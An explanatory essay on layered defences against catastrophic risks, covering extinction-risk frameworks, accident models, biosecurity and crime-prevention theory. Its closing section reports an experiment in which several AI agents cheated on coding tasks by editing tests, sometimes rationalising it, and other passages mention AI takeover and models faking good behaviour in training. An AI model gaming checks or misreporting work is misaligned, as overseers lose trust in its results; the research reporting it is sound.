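- A ubiquity risk is present everywhere people could live, like the radiation from a nearby gamma-ray burst.
- A vector risk travels with people, like an infection.
- An agency risk involves someone, or possibly a machine, deliberately trying to reach everybody.
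- A habitat risk leaves an environment that can't support human life.
- A capability risk removes some ability that a society needs to survive in the long run.

A remote shelter might protect its occupants from a virus but not from an enemy who knew where it was. The benefit of building more shelters is disputed even against a virus. The researcher Nick Beckstead has argued that they would add little, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

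### Two nuclear wars

Every risk belongs to one class at each layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with five cases.

| Case | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pathogen | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid impact causes a long winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
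| A conventional proxy war becomes nuclear, and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| An AI system improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

Two nuclear wars can involve the same weapons but require different preventive measures. In one, a false alarm leads a government to strike first. Better sensors or an end to launch on warning would make this less likely. In the other, a government chooses to use nuclear weapons as a conventional war escalates. Better sensors would not help here because the government is not reacting to a false alarm, but diplomacy that kept the war from spreading might.

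Survivors would also need different things in each case. In a nuclear winter, they would need food that grows without sunlight. In the other case, enough people survive the cold, but they can't rebuild, and they eventually die in a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. They would need technical knowledge and working tools more than emergency food.

The two wars share one class, because in both a few people can cause enormous destruction. Reducing the number of weapons ready to fire would therefore lower both risks. Their origins also overlap in practice, because a false alarm is more convincing during a crisis, so diplomacy can reduce accidents too.

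The entry for AI now looks out of date. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the risk unseen because they knew of no learning algorithm that could behave this way. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists sudden loss of control among the dangers that leading AI companies typically assess their models for. If developers test for a danger, they have foreseen it, so "accident" is the better label. The remedy is then to design against a known hazard or choose not to build the system, rather than to search for unknown hazards.

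### Why small probabilities multiply

A risk has to get past all three layers to cause extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues multiply three probabilities:

*p = c × g × e*

Here *p* is the probability that the risk causes human extinction within a given period, such as this century. The other terms are:

- *c*, the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe;
- *g*, the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has happened;
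- *e*, the probability that humanity dies out, given that the catastrophe has become global.

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.1. Then *p* is 0.01, or 1%. Halving any one of the three factors halves *p* to 0.005. Subtracting the same amount from each has unequal effects:

- Cutting *c* by 0.05 gives 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0075.
- Cutting *g* by 0.05 gives 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.009.
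- Cutting *e* by 0.05 gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005.

The results differ because 0.05 is a quarter of *c*, a tenth of *g* and half of *e*. Cutting *c* by an amount *d* lowers *p* by *d × g × e*, which depends on the other two layers, but cutting *c* by a given percentage lowers *p* by the same percentage regardless of those layers. Planners should therefore compare relative changes, and ask how many times a given sum of money could halve each factor.

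This rule can favour spending on a layer that is already strong and rule out spending on a weak one. For example, once a large asteroid has hit, the damage is almost certain to become global, so *g* is close to 1, and nobody has a good way to halve it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production.

They recommend spreading a large budget over all three layers when each has a reasonable chance of working. The argument assumes diminishing returns, so each further halving in a layer costs more than the last. Suppose that in every layer the first halving costs $10 million and the second costs $20 million. A planner who spends $30 million on prevention gets two halvings, which leave a quarter of the original risk. Splitting the money equally pays for one halving in each layer, which leaves an eighth. With just $10 million, the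 planner can afford only one halving and has no reason to split the money.

This advice depends on diminishing returns. If prevention could keep halving *c* for $10 million each time, while each halving in the other layers always cost $20 million, all the money should go to prevention. Spreading a budget too thinly could also waste it, because some measures, such as an asteroid-deflection system, do nothing until they are complete. The rule covers how to divide money among the layers of defence against one risk, not how to divide it between different risks.

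### Risk factors and layers that fail together

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factors" for conditions that weaken several layers of defence at once but are not plausible causes of extinction themselves. Regional wars are one example, because they make it harder for states to cooperate. Growing economic interdependence is another, because it could leave survivors of a disaster less able to manage alone.

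Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two aircraft on a runway at Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced flights to divert there, and the congestion meant that aircraft could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack contributed to the collision indirectly, by disabling a safeguard that would normally have prevented it.

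Estimating the layers separately is dangerous because risk factors can weaken several of them at once. In the following illustrative case, the world spends 90% of the time in normal conditions and 10% in war or political breakdown, when all three defences are weaker.

| Conditions | *c* | *g* | *e* | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times (90%) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
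| War or breakdown (10%) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.072 |
| Weighted average | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.075 | 0.0081 |

The true average risk is 0.0081. If three teams of specialists each estimated the average for one layer and someone multiplied their answers, the result would be 0.13 × 0.24 × 0.075, or about 0.0023, less than a third of the true figure. As with hazard and vulnerability, multiplying averages underestimates the risk when the factors rise together.

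The formula is still correct, because *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities. They apply to cases in which the earlier defences have already failed, and war is more likely in those cases. In the example, war or breakdown occurs in 10% of all cases, but in 31% of those in which a catastrophe has happened and 57% of those in which it has become global. The correct values are therefore about 0.32 for *g* and 0.19 for *e*, and multiplying these by 0.13 gives 0.0081 again. Someone estimating resilience should ask how well people would recover after prevention and response had both failed, which would be much harder than recovering on an average day.

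The example also shows how much acting on risk factors can reduce the total risk. War and breakdown account for 0.0072 of that total, almost nine-tenths. If diplomats halved the time spent in those conditions, the total would fall by 44%, to about 0.0046. Halving all three factors in normal times would lower it by only 10%. Governments could achieve about as large a reduction as the diplomats by making one layer twice as effective in wartime, perhaps by keeping food reserves at home instead of relying on imports.

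These figures leave out the cost, and reducing the frequency of war may be far harder than building a grain store. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say it is an open question whether extra money does more good against specific risks, groups of risks or risk factors. The term "risk factor" is broad enough to cover almost any social problem, so people who propose spending to reduce one should be able to name the layer of defence it weakens and give some evidence of how much.

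Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't model how measures in one layer affect another. They do give the example of travel restrictions during a pandemic, which could slow research on a treatment but might also hinder a malicious group planning its own attack.

### Swiss cheese and bow-ties

Safety researchers drew diagrams of layered defences long before anyone applied the idea to extinction risks. *Patient safety in dentistry* dates the best-known diagram, the Swiss cheese model, to work by James Reason in 1990. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* explains that some holes are active failures, such as a mistake by a nurse or a pilot, and others are latent failures, such as a bad management decision or a flawed design.

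According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes in Reason's model open and close at random, and harm follows when they line up. This may be a fair description of hospital errors, but it fits terrorism poorly because attackers look for the holes, and wartime poorly because one cause can open holes in every slice.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that a model's assumptions affect the results of an analysis, and it classes Swiss cheese as a chain-of-events model. An investigator who expects a failed barrier may miss that every part worked as intended but the parts interacted badly.

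A bow-tie diagram is more specific. An engineer puts one unwanted event, such as a leak of toxic gas, in the centre and draws lines connecting it to possible causes on the left and possible consequences on the right. The engineer then marks barriers on each line, with prevention on the left and response and resilience on the right. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' framework differs mainly in dividing the right-hand side in two, at the point where a catastrophe becomes global.

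A bow-tie diagram is useful because someone has to name every barrier, which makes it easier to ask who maintains each one. But barriers on separate lines may look independent when they rely on the same power supply or the same official. The diagram shows this shared dependence only if the engineer thinks to include it.

### Maps of the path to harm

Researchers have recently drawn similar maps for AI and biology. Chin covers six catastrophic risks from AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each risk, Chin traces a path from a hazard through an event to a consequence, and looks for measures near the hazard (upstream) and near the harm (downstream). Each path resembles a bow-tie diagram with a single line.

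In the biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for designing biological agents, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Developers could limit the tool's capabilities upstream, and health agencies could prepare for a pandemic downstream.

The balance between prevention, response and resilience depends on the risk. For a sudden takeover by a highly capable AI system, Chin proposes mainly upstream measures, including halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. For a gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces workers until people lose their autonomy, the hazard is a set of useful abilities that most people want. Chin therefore focuses downstream, on how societies adopt AI and how people meet their basic needs.

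The format doesn't fit all six risks. Emissions from data centres build up continuously, so there is no single event to put in the middle. The hazard in the geopolitical case, an unstable world in which any incident could start a war, is really a risk factor.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions: intent, competency (whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful), entity (human or AI), polarity (one agent or several), linearity, reach and order (direct or knock-on effects). Chin suggests measures for each dimension, such as customer checks for intentional misuse. Some labels are doubtful. For example, Chin labels the reach of AI-assisted biological weapons "internalized", meaning that the harm mostly stays with those involved in the activity, but the victims of a pandemic would mostly be bystanders.

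Chin acknowledges that the labels are subjective, that each map covers only one scenario and that none includes probabilities. The scenario for a sudden takeover comes from a work of fiction. The maps help identify places to intervene, but they can't show which place matters most.

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, covers a narrower subject in more detail. It traces two routes to biological harm, deliberate misuse and a laboratory accident, from an idea through planning, materials and laboratory work to release and possible spread. Criminologists use a similar step-by-step method, the crime script, to analyse offences.

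Drawing the two routes together shows which safeguards they share. Controls on dangerous materials and preparations for a pandemic can affect both. Other safeguards work on only one route, even if they look general. Police may stop a terrorist before an attack but can't stop a researcher from spilling a sample, and better laboratory practice does little to stop a terrorist.

Batalis also finds that, as of December 2024, most US oversight of risky biological research depended on federal funding. Of five main sets of federal rules and guidelines, only the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain high-risk pathogens and toxins, applied regardless of funding. A privately funded laboratory could therefore fall outside several layers of defence because it received no federal money.

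Batalis favours layering imperfect measures over waiting for perfect ones. A list of controlled pathogens will omit new agents, and some people will find ways around it, but it reduces the risk compared with no oversight. Restrictions on AI models would prevent only some biological risks, whereas later safeguards can also work against threats that don't involve AI. Each restriction can hinder legitimate research, so adding layers is not always better.

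Specialists in biological weapons have had their own version of layered defence since the early 1990s, which they call the web of prevention. Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues (2021), in *The vital importance of a web of prevention*, describe it as a set of policies that reinforce each other across two international regimes:

- The biosecurity regime aims to prevent deliberate release. It consists of the ban on biological weapons, export controls, counter-terrorism, and the physical security of laboratories together with the management of dual-use research.
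- The biosafety regime aims to prevent accidental release and also covers natural disease. It consists of human, animal and food health, the protection of biodiversity from modified organisms, and the safe handling and transport of pathogens.

These measures are more like a web than a row of slices, because they have no fixed order and often support each other. An international standard for managing laboratory risks, for instance, can prevent accidents and make theft harder. Investigators may never establish whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, so a response that depended on knowing the cause could come too late. The World Health Organization has recommended adding preparations for deliberate releases to existing public health systems instead of building separate ones.

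That advice saves money, but it also means a failing health system would weaken the defence against all three kinds of outbreak. The web also has gaps. Novossiolova and colleagues note that some states had not ratified the main agreements as of 2021, and that no designated international mechanism coordinates the response to a deliberate attack. They make a good case that the regimes should work together, but they don't measure how much safer the web makes people.

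### Shared weaknesses and complacency

Critics of layered defence can object that adding layers achieves little if they all have the same weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much it matters whether safety techniques fail together. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, which is worse than relying on a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

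Dung and Mai assessed whether seven techniques for making AI systems safe could fail under each of seven conditions. The techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that people rate highly, shared almost all their weaknesses. Several would fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour. Six of the seven were vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, in which a model behaves well in training but badly in unfamiliar situations. Dung and Mai stress that their ratings come from theory and judgement. Knowing that two techniques share a weakness also isn't enough to tell how often they would fail together.

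People can also undermine a layer because they know that others exist. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many US experts wanted more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan warned, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), that this could make the facilities less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists the three mechanisms that Sagan proposed:

- In a common-mode error, one cause defeats several protections at once. A dishonest guard, for example, could help attackers get past all the others.
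- In social shirking, each guard makes less effort because others are also on watch.
- In overcompensation, people who feel well protected take greater risks.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system as it gained more guards, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible but not how often it occurs at real facilities. Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreeing that guards, unlike spare machine parts, affect each other's performance. Bunn thought the problem arises almost anywhere managers decide how many people to assign to a critical safety task.

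Complacency can cancel the benefit of a new layer. In the earlier illustration, *c* was 0.2, *g* was 0.5 and *e* was 0.1. If a government halves *g* to 0.25 by improving its pandemic response, but laboratories then become so careless that *c* doubles to 0.4, the probability of extinction remains 0.01.

Defenders of layering can reply that these are reasons to choose layers carefully, not to rely on only one. Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing techniques that fail under different conditions, even if they are less reliable individually. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a new one fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one does, both will fail together 5% of the time. If the new one instead fails 20% of the time, but independently of the existing one, both will fail together only 2% of the time.

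Dung and Mai suggest combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, in which developers alter patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. These techniques have mostly different weaknesses, although both are among the six that are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

Prevention, response and resilience often depend on different people and equipment, so they are less likely to fail together than a stack of similar AI techniques. For example, a fault in a missile-warning system won't damage a food reserve. Complacency is harder to design out, but managers can test each layer as if the others had already failed and make a named person responsible for each layer.

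This reply is weakest for agency risks, because an adversary that can defeat one layer could probably defeat the next. If a highly capable AI system had already overcome prevention, *g* and *e* might both be close to 1. Under Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' own rule, most of the money would then go to prevention.

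## Reducing the opportunity for deliberate misuse

Some catastrophes would happen only if someone set out to cause them, and that person could study each safeguard and look for a way past it. Environmental criminologists have spent decades studying smaller versions of this problem, such as burglary and car theft. They focus more on the immediate circumstances of an offence than on the offender's character.

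### Offenders, targets and guardians

In 1979 the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which holds that a crime happens when a likely offender and a suitable target are in the same place at the same time with no capable guardian present. They wanted to explain why crime in the United States had risen after the Second World War while incomes and education improved. Part of their answer was that crime could rise without people becoming more inclined to commit it, because more people spent the day away from home, leaving houses empty, and valuable goods had become lighter and easier to carry off.

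A guardian can be any person or device whose presence makes an offence less likely to succeed, such as a neighbour or an alarm. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) notes that guardianship depends on capability, so a camera that nobody watches may protect very little. It also notes that the theory deliberately leaves motives aside, which is why Felson preferred "likely" offender to "motivated" offender.

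Later researchers added the handler, such as a parent or supervisor, who influences the offender, and the place manager, who controls the setting. In a laboratory, the likely offender might be a technician with a grudge and the target a freezer of dangerous samples. A colleague who must be present whenever someone opens the freezer is a guardian, the technician's supervisor is a handler, and the laboratory director is the place manager.

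Governments, funders and other "super-controllers" influence all these people indirectly. *A Systematic Review of the Criminogenic Potential of Synthetic Biology* (Elgabry, Nesbeth and Johnson, 2020) recommends working through super-controllers because a few of them can affect a whole industry. For example, it reports that members of a single consortium account for 80% of the world's capacity to make synthetic genes.

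The theory fits online offences less well, because an attacker and a target need not meet in a physical place. Someone seeking help from an AI model could be on another continent. The nearest equivalent of a place is the online service, and the company that runs it is the place manager.

### Five ways to discourage an offence

Situational crime prevention, which the criminologist Ronald Clarke developed, turns these ideas into practical measures. It assumes that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, however roughly, and that changing the situation can change their decision. Clarke and Derek Cornish later listed 25 techniques under five headings. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) applies the headings to computers, with automatic security updates as an example of increasing the effort an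 attacker needs. The same headings can organise safeguards on dangerous technologies.

| Mechanism | Ordinary crime | Dangerous technology |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Locks on doors | DNA suppliers check their customers and orders |
| Raise the risk | Street lights that help neighbours see | AI companies monitor accounts for repeated dangerous requests |
| Reduce the reward | Marks that make stolen goods hard to sell | Vaccine stocks limit how many people an attacker could kill |
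| Reduce provocations | Separate entrances for rival football fans | Laboratory managers settle staff grievances early |
| Remove excuses | Signs stating the rules | Clear law on who may release particles to cool the climate |

These mechanisms work better on some attackers than on others. Raising the risk of arrest may do little to deter an attacker who expects to die, but a missing ingredient would stop that attacker as surely as any other. Vaccines and food reserves, which belong to response and resilience, could also help prevent attacks by people who want to kill as many as possible, because they reduce the number of deaths an attacker can expect. This would only work if the attacker knows about them and believes they will be effective.

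Clear rules remove excuses for misusing a technology. They could stop people who still care whether they are doing wrong, though they seem unlikely to stop a terrorist. For example, a scientist might skip an approval process because the rules are vague, or a private group might release particles into the stratosphere in the belief that it is helping.

### Following an offence step by step

A crime script, which Cornish introduced in 1994, breaks an offence into the steps an offender must complete. For burglary these might be choosing a house, getting in, taking goods, leaving, and selling the goods. Batalis's map of biological misuse has the same structure. The aim is to find the earliest step at which someone could interrupt the offence cheaply.

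Early steps toward an attack give guardians more time to act, but are harder to distinguish from legitimate activity. Many people read about viruses or buy laboratory equipment, so a measure at that stage would affect thousands of researchers for every attacker. A missing dangerous sample is much clearer evidence of a threat, but guardians then have much less time to respond.

A script also suggests why complicated attacks fail. If an attack has five steps and an offender has a 50% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is:

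*0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%*

As with layers of defence, multiplying averages can badly underestimate the risk, here because offenders differ in skill. Suppose half of them have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is still 50%, but about 30% of all attempts now succeed, nearly all of them by the skilled group. Safeguards that stop only beginners may therefore leave most of the danger in place. Experienced insiders are especially worrying because their training and legitimate access get them past several steps.

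### Research on biological crime

In *Bioterrorism*, William Clark (2009) argued that analysts of biological attacks should study the attackers' capabilities and weapons as closely as the possible targets. He expected this to produce a more realistic estimate of the threat and a better division of counter-terrorism money. By the end of 2009 the United States would have spent more than $60 billion preparing for bioterrorism, although Clark counted no verified death from it.

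That count is questionable, because anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI later attributed the letters to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. Five deaths are still very few compared with the spending, and Clark's case for studying capabilities holds. But if the FBI was right, the attacker was someone the government had trusted to work on defence, so hiring more biodefence researchers can add likely offenders as well as guardians.

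Elgabry and colleagues looked more broadly at crimes that synthetic biology could make possible. They retrieved 794 records in 2019, read 177 in full and retained 15, none of which described a crime that someone had committed. Six reported experiments in which researchers attacked a system to test its security. The other nine were speculative and drew mostly on expert workshops and imagined scenarios.

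The 15 studies contained 13 methods of attack, which Elgabry and colleagues sorted into eight types of crime:

- Four are already feasible: discrimination using biological data, attacks on computer-controlled laboratories, malicious software carried in DNA, and unregulated biological experiments.
- Four may come later: making drugs at home, illegal gene editing, manipulating the brain through gut microbes, and blackmail with genetic information.

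Seven of the 13 methods extend older crimes, and six would be impossible without biotechnology. Most involve privacy, computers or drugs, and only three of the 15 studies discussed making pathogens more dangerous. The review is therefore better evidence about future biological crime in general than about catastrophes. It also excluded war crimes, agriculture and opinion pieces, which limited what it could find.

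The studies most often mentioned five kinds of offender: hackers, biohackers, rogue laboratory staff, careless employees and states. Only the first two were outsiders, so a laboratory that relied on fences alone would not be protected against the other three.

Elgabry and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of reports doesn't prove that no crimes have occurred, because investigators might not recognise a new kind of offence. They recommend more "ethical hacking", in which experts look for weaknesses before criminals do. Such tests can show that a barrier is weak, but not how many people would try to get past it.

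In a later study, *The Future of Biotechnology Crime*, the same researchers (Elgabry, Nesbeth and Johnson, 2022) separately questioned two groups of experts over three rounds, one including security and intelligence professionals and the other including biohackers. Both groups expected misuse of the computer systems behind medical devices and hospitals, through data breaches and corporate espionage, and both recommended better public understanding of biosecurity and more money for biotechnology security. The group that included biohackers produced more scenarios and held more varied views, which is a good reason to consult such experts. Agreement between the groups makes a scenario worth checking but doesn't show how likely it is.

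Johnson (2024), in *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention*, says governments, police and academics have mostly reacted to new forms of crime after they appear. Online fraud and related offences are now as common in England and Wales as traditional offences. Governments could learn from early online frauds and improve their defences, but they might not get that chance after a first engineered pandemic. This is a reason to plan for such crimes before they happen, even though doing so may seem premature.

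### Whether blocked offenders go elsewhere

Critics often object that situational prevention only displaces crime. Offenders may change the place, time, target, method or type of offence, or someone else may take up the opportunity. A group that cannot obtain a material in one country might try a country with weaker controls, or choose a weapon that doesn't require it.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested the objection that blocking crime merely displaces it. They reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting, which contained 574 observations of possible side effects. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27%, they found a diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure did not directly protect. The rest showed neither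 effect.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, the figures are a general guide, and two reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The 26% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere.

Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the size of the effects. Researchers do this with the weighted displacement quotient:

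*WDQ = change in (B ÷ C) / change in (A ÷ C)*

Here *A* is the number of crimes in the protected area, *B* the number in a surrounding zone where offenders might move, and *C* the number in a separate control area. Suppose burglaries fall from 200 to 100 in the protected area and rise from 100 to 120 in the surrounding zone, while the control area stays at 1,000. The quotient is 0.02 divided by −0.10, or −0.2, so displacement has cancelled a fifth of the benefit. A quotient of −1 would mean that displacement had cancelled the whole benefit, and a positive quotient would indicate diffusion.

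In the 13 evaluations, displacement cancelled only part of the benefit when it occurred, and diffusion was slightly more likely than displacement. Later reviews of situational measures and of policing in small areas reached similar results. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) adds that many offenders give up when they lose an easy target. In interviews that Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity after being thwarted. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day.

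Burglars who give up so easily may have little in common with a terrorist who has planned an attack for years. Most of the studies also looked for displacement to nearby streets over short periods, but a terrorist might move to another country or change weapons. Evidence on terrorism is less reassuring. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that airport metal detectors had reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking had increased.

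Even then, displacement can be an improvement. An attacker who abandons a plan to release a pathogen and uses a knife instead may still kill several people, but can't start a pandemic. Criminologists call a shift to something less harmful benign displacement. Displacement would be malign if a ban on one well-known pathogen led an attacker to a more contagious one that the ban didn't cover. Very few weapons could kill a large share of humanity, so controls that covered all of them would leave an attacker with only less harmful substitutes.

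### Offenders who need to succeed only once

A city that halves its burglaries has made obvious progress. Halving the success rate of attacks that could each kill a billion people may seem inadequate, because one success would be a disaster. How much the reduction helps depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

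*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each of 20 attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Halving each attempt's chance of success lowers that to 40%, which is still high. With only two attempts, the same change nearly halves the overall chance, from about 10% to 5%. Safeguards that only reduce the odds of success are therefore most useful when attempts are rare. If attempts become common, planners need barriers that almost nobody can pass and ways to limit the damage.

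Very determined offenders will make more attempts and sacrifice more, but determination doesn't give them skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and trained scientists, tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s and failed. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Technical difficulty displaced the sect to another weapon, but it also prevented harm that might have been worse.

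The rarity of attacks also makes it hard to measure how well safeguards prevent pandemics. Police can count burglaries, but a year without an attack could mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody tried. Analysts can instead study failed plots and test whether safeguards stop particular steps in a script. The results will be less certain than those for burglary, and analysts will learn little from them about offenders whom nobody has yet noticed.

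### How many people would want to do it

In *Who would destroy the world?*, Émile Torres (2018) considered who might choose to end humanity if they had the means. The candidates include apocalyptic religious groups, radical environmentalists who think the planet would be better off without people, people who believe that ending all life would end suffering, and individuals with private motives, such as some mass shooters. These examples show that the motive exists, but they don't provide a reliable count of the people who have it, and many who express it would never act on it.

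Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, conclude that terrorists' ambitions to destroy humanity have far exceeded their abilities. A direct attack on humanity's survival would require extraordinary capability. They also describe easier routes, in which terrorists sabotage measures against another danger or damage the wider systems people depend on. For example, an attack that stopped a long-running climate engineering programme could cause termination shock without any weapon of mass destruction.

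The number of people able and willing to attempt a catastrophic attack depends on three quantities:

*capable offenders = population × share willing × share able*

The formula assumes that willingness and ability are unrelated. If one person in 10 million were willing, a population of 8 billion would include 800 willing people. If one in 100,000 people had the ability, the expected number of capable offenders would be 0.008. If technology raised that share to one in 1,000, the expected number would rise a hundredfold to 0.8, without anybody becoming more violent. Years of scientific training may screen out some people who want mass death, and a technology that replaced the training would weaken that protection too.

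AI models could have this effect if they gave beginners the practical help that now comes from experienced colleagues. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represented a workflow from virus research. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only ordinary internet resources.

About 5% of the AI group completed the workflow, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a lower chance of success to more than double the chance.

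These results count against the claim that AI models in 2025 could quickly turn beginners into capable virologists. They don't rule out a smaller benefit, because only a handful of people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The results also don't cover people who already have laboratory skills and might need help with only one difficult step. AI companies have since released much stronger models, so the trial can't show how much effort a novice would save today.

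### Root causes and the reasoning offender

The displacement studies show that blocking an opportunity for crime can reduce crime rather than only shift it. Some critics think governments should address the reasons people offend, such as poverty, humiliation or extremist belief. The strongest form of this view holds that offenders' characters fix the amount of crime, which the studies contradict. The criminologist Nick Tilley also asks whether crime would rise if everyone removed their existing security, because if it would, opportunity must affect the amount of crime.

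Work on root causes can still help, especially when it prevents wars or grievances that many people share. It is less dependable against an offender acting alone, because nobody can ensure that not one person in 8 billion wants mass death. It is also slower than securing dangerous materials, which a government can do within months. The two approaches compete for funding but rarely conflict.

Bouhana (2013), in *The reasoning criminal vs. Homer Simpson*, makes a more fundamental criticism of the simple decision model used by supporters of situational prevention, in which offenders compare costs and benefits as best they can. When evidence shows that anger, shame or addiction affects an offender, supporters redefine these influences as costs or rewards. Bouhana argues that a model adjusted to fit every possible choice can't explain any of them. Opportunities also don't cause crimes directly,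 because a person first has to notice them and regard them as opportunities.

The criticism is persuasive as a point about theory, and Bouhana accepts that situational measures have worked against many kinds of crime. But Bouhana's argument relies partly on experiments suggesting that people have less self-control after using it, and a later replication in 23 laboratories found almost no such effect.

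Given the doubts about how offenders reason, safeguards against the worst outcomes from dangerous technologies should depend more on physical or technical barriers than on threats. A warning works only if the offender reads it, believes it and cares about the penalty. A lock restricts what a person can do, whether they are planning calmly or enraged.

### AI systems as possible offenders

Criminologists first studied AI as a tool or target of human offenders. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that they should now also study AI agents as actors themselves, because these agents can plan and act with little supervision. Campedelli calls behaviour deviant if it departs from what people expect of a system, unlawful if it breaks a rule, and criminal if it breaks criminal law. If two AI agents pushed up prices in an online market without breaking any law, their behaviour would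 only be deviant. With these terms, people can discuss harmful conduct without claiming that a machine has a guilty mind.

Theories about human offenders may not apply to machines. Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 11 families of theory with records of AI incidents and found that three matched most closely:

- Routine activity theory and situational prevention suggest stronger control over the agent, its targets and its surroundings.
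- Theories of organisational deviance and safety suggest stronger safeguards and better ways to escalate warnings inside the organisations involved.
- Strain theory, which Robert Merton proposed in 1938, says that people may turn to illegitimate means when a goal matters more than the rules for reaching it. It suggests setting achievable goals and giving agents an approved way to stop.

Lemieux and Abouzeid expected theories about opportunity to transfer to machines better than theories about emotion or social attachment, because opportunity theories assume less about what happens inside the machine. This is reasonable, but their evidence covers only harmful departures that were detected and disclosed. It can show that a theory fits those incidents, but not that the theory identifies their cause.

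Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a more direct experiment. They gave AI agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five automatic tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. They told the agents to follow the specification, but also that a task would be accepted when every test passed. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the faulty one.

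Half the runs included a guardian, in the form of a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. The experiment also compared no pressure with a history of repeated failure and with a threat of shutdown. Five models attempted every task under each of the six combinations, for 600 runs in all. Ozer and Nti later added two models as an exploratory extension.

| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
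|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 41 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 57 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

Across the five original models, the notice lowered the odds of cheating by an estimated 40%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 65% reduction to a 2% increase, and after correction for testing several hypotheses, the result did not meet Ozer and Nti's preregistered threshold (adjusted p = 0.093). The effect also differed greatly between models. The notice seems to have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, but these comparisons were exploratory.

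The notice affected DeepSeek's and Qwen's written reasoning more than their actions. The share of cheating runs in which the reasoning mentioned possible detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. In one run, Qwen wrote in its reasoning that a human auditor would understand why it had edited the faulty test.

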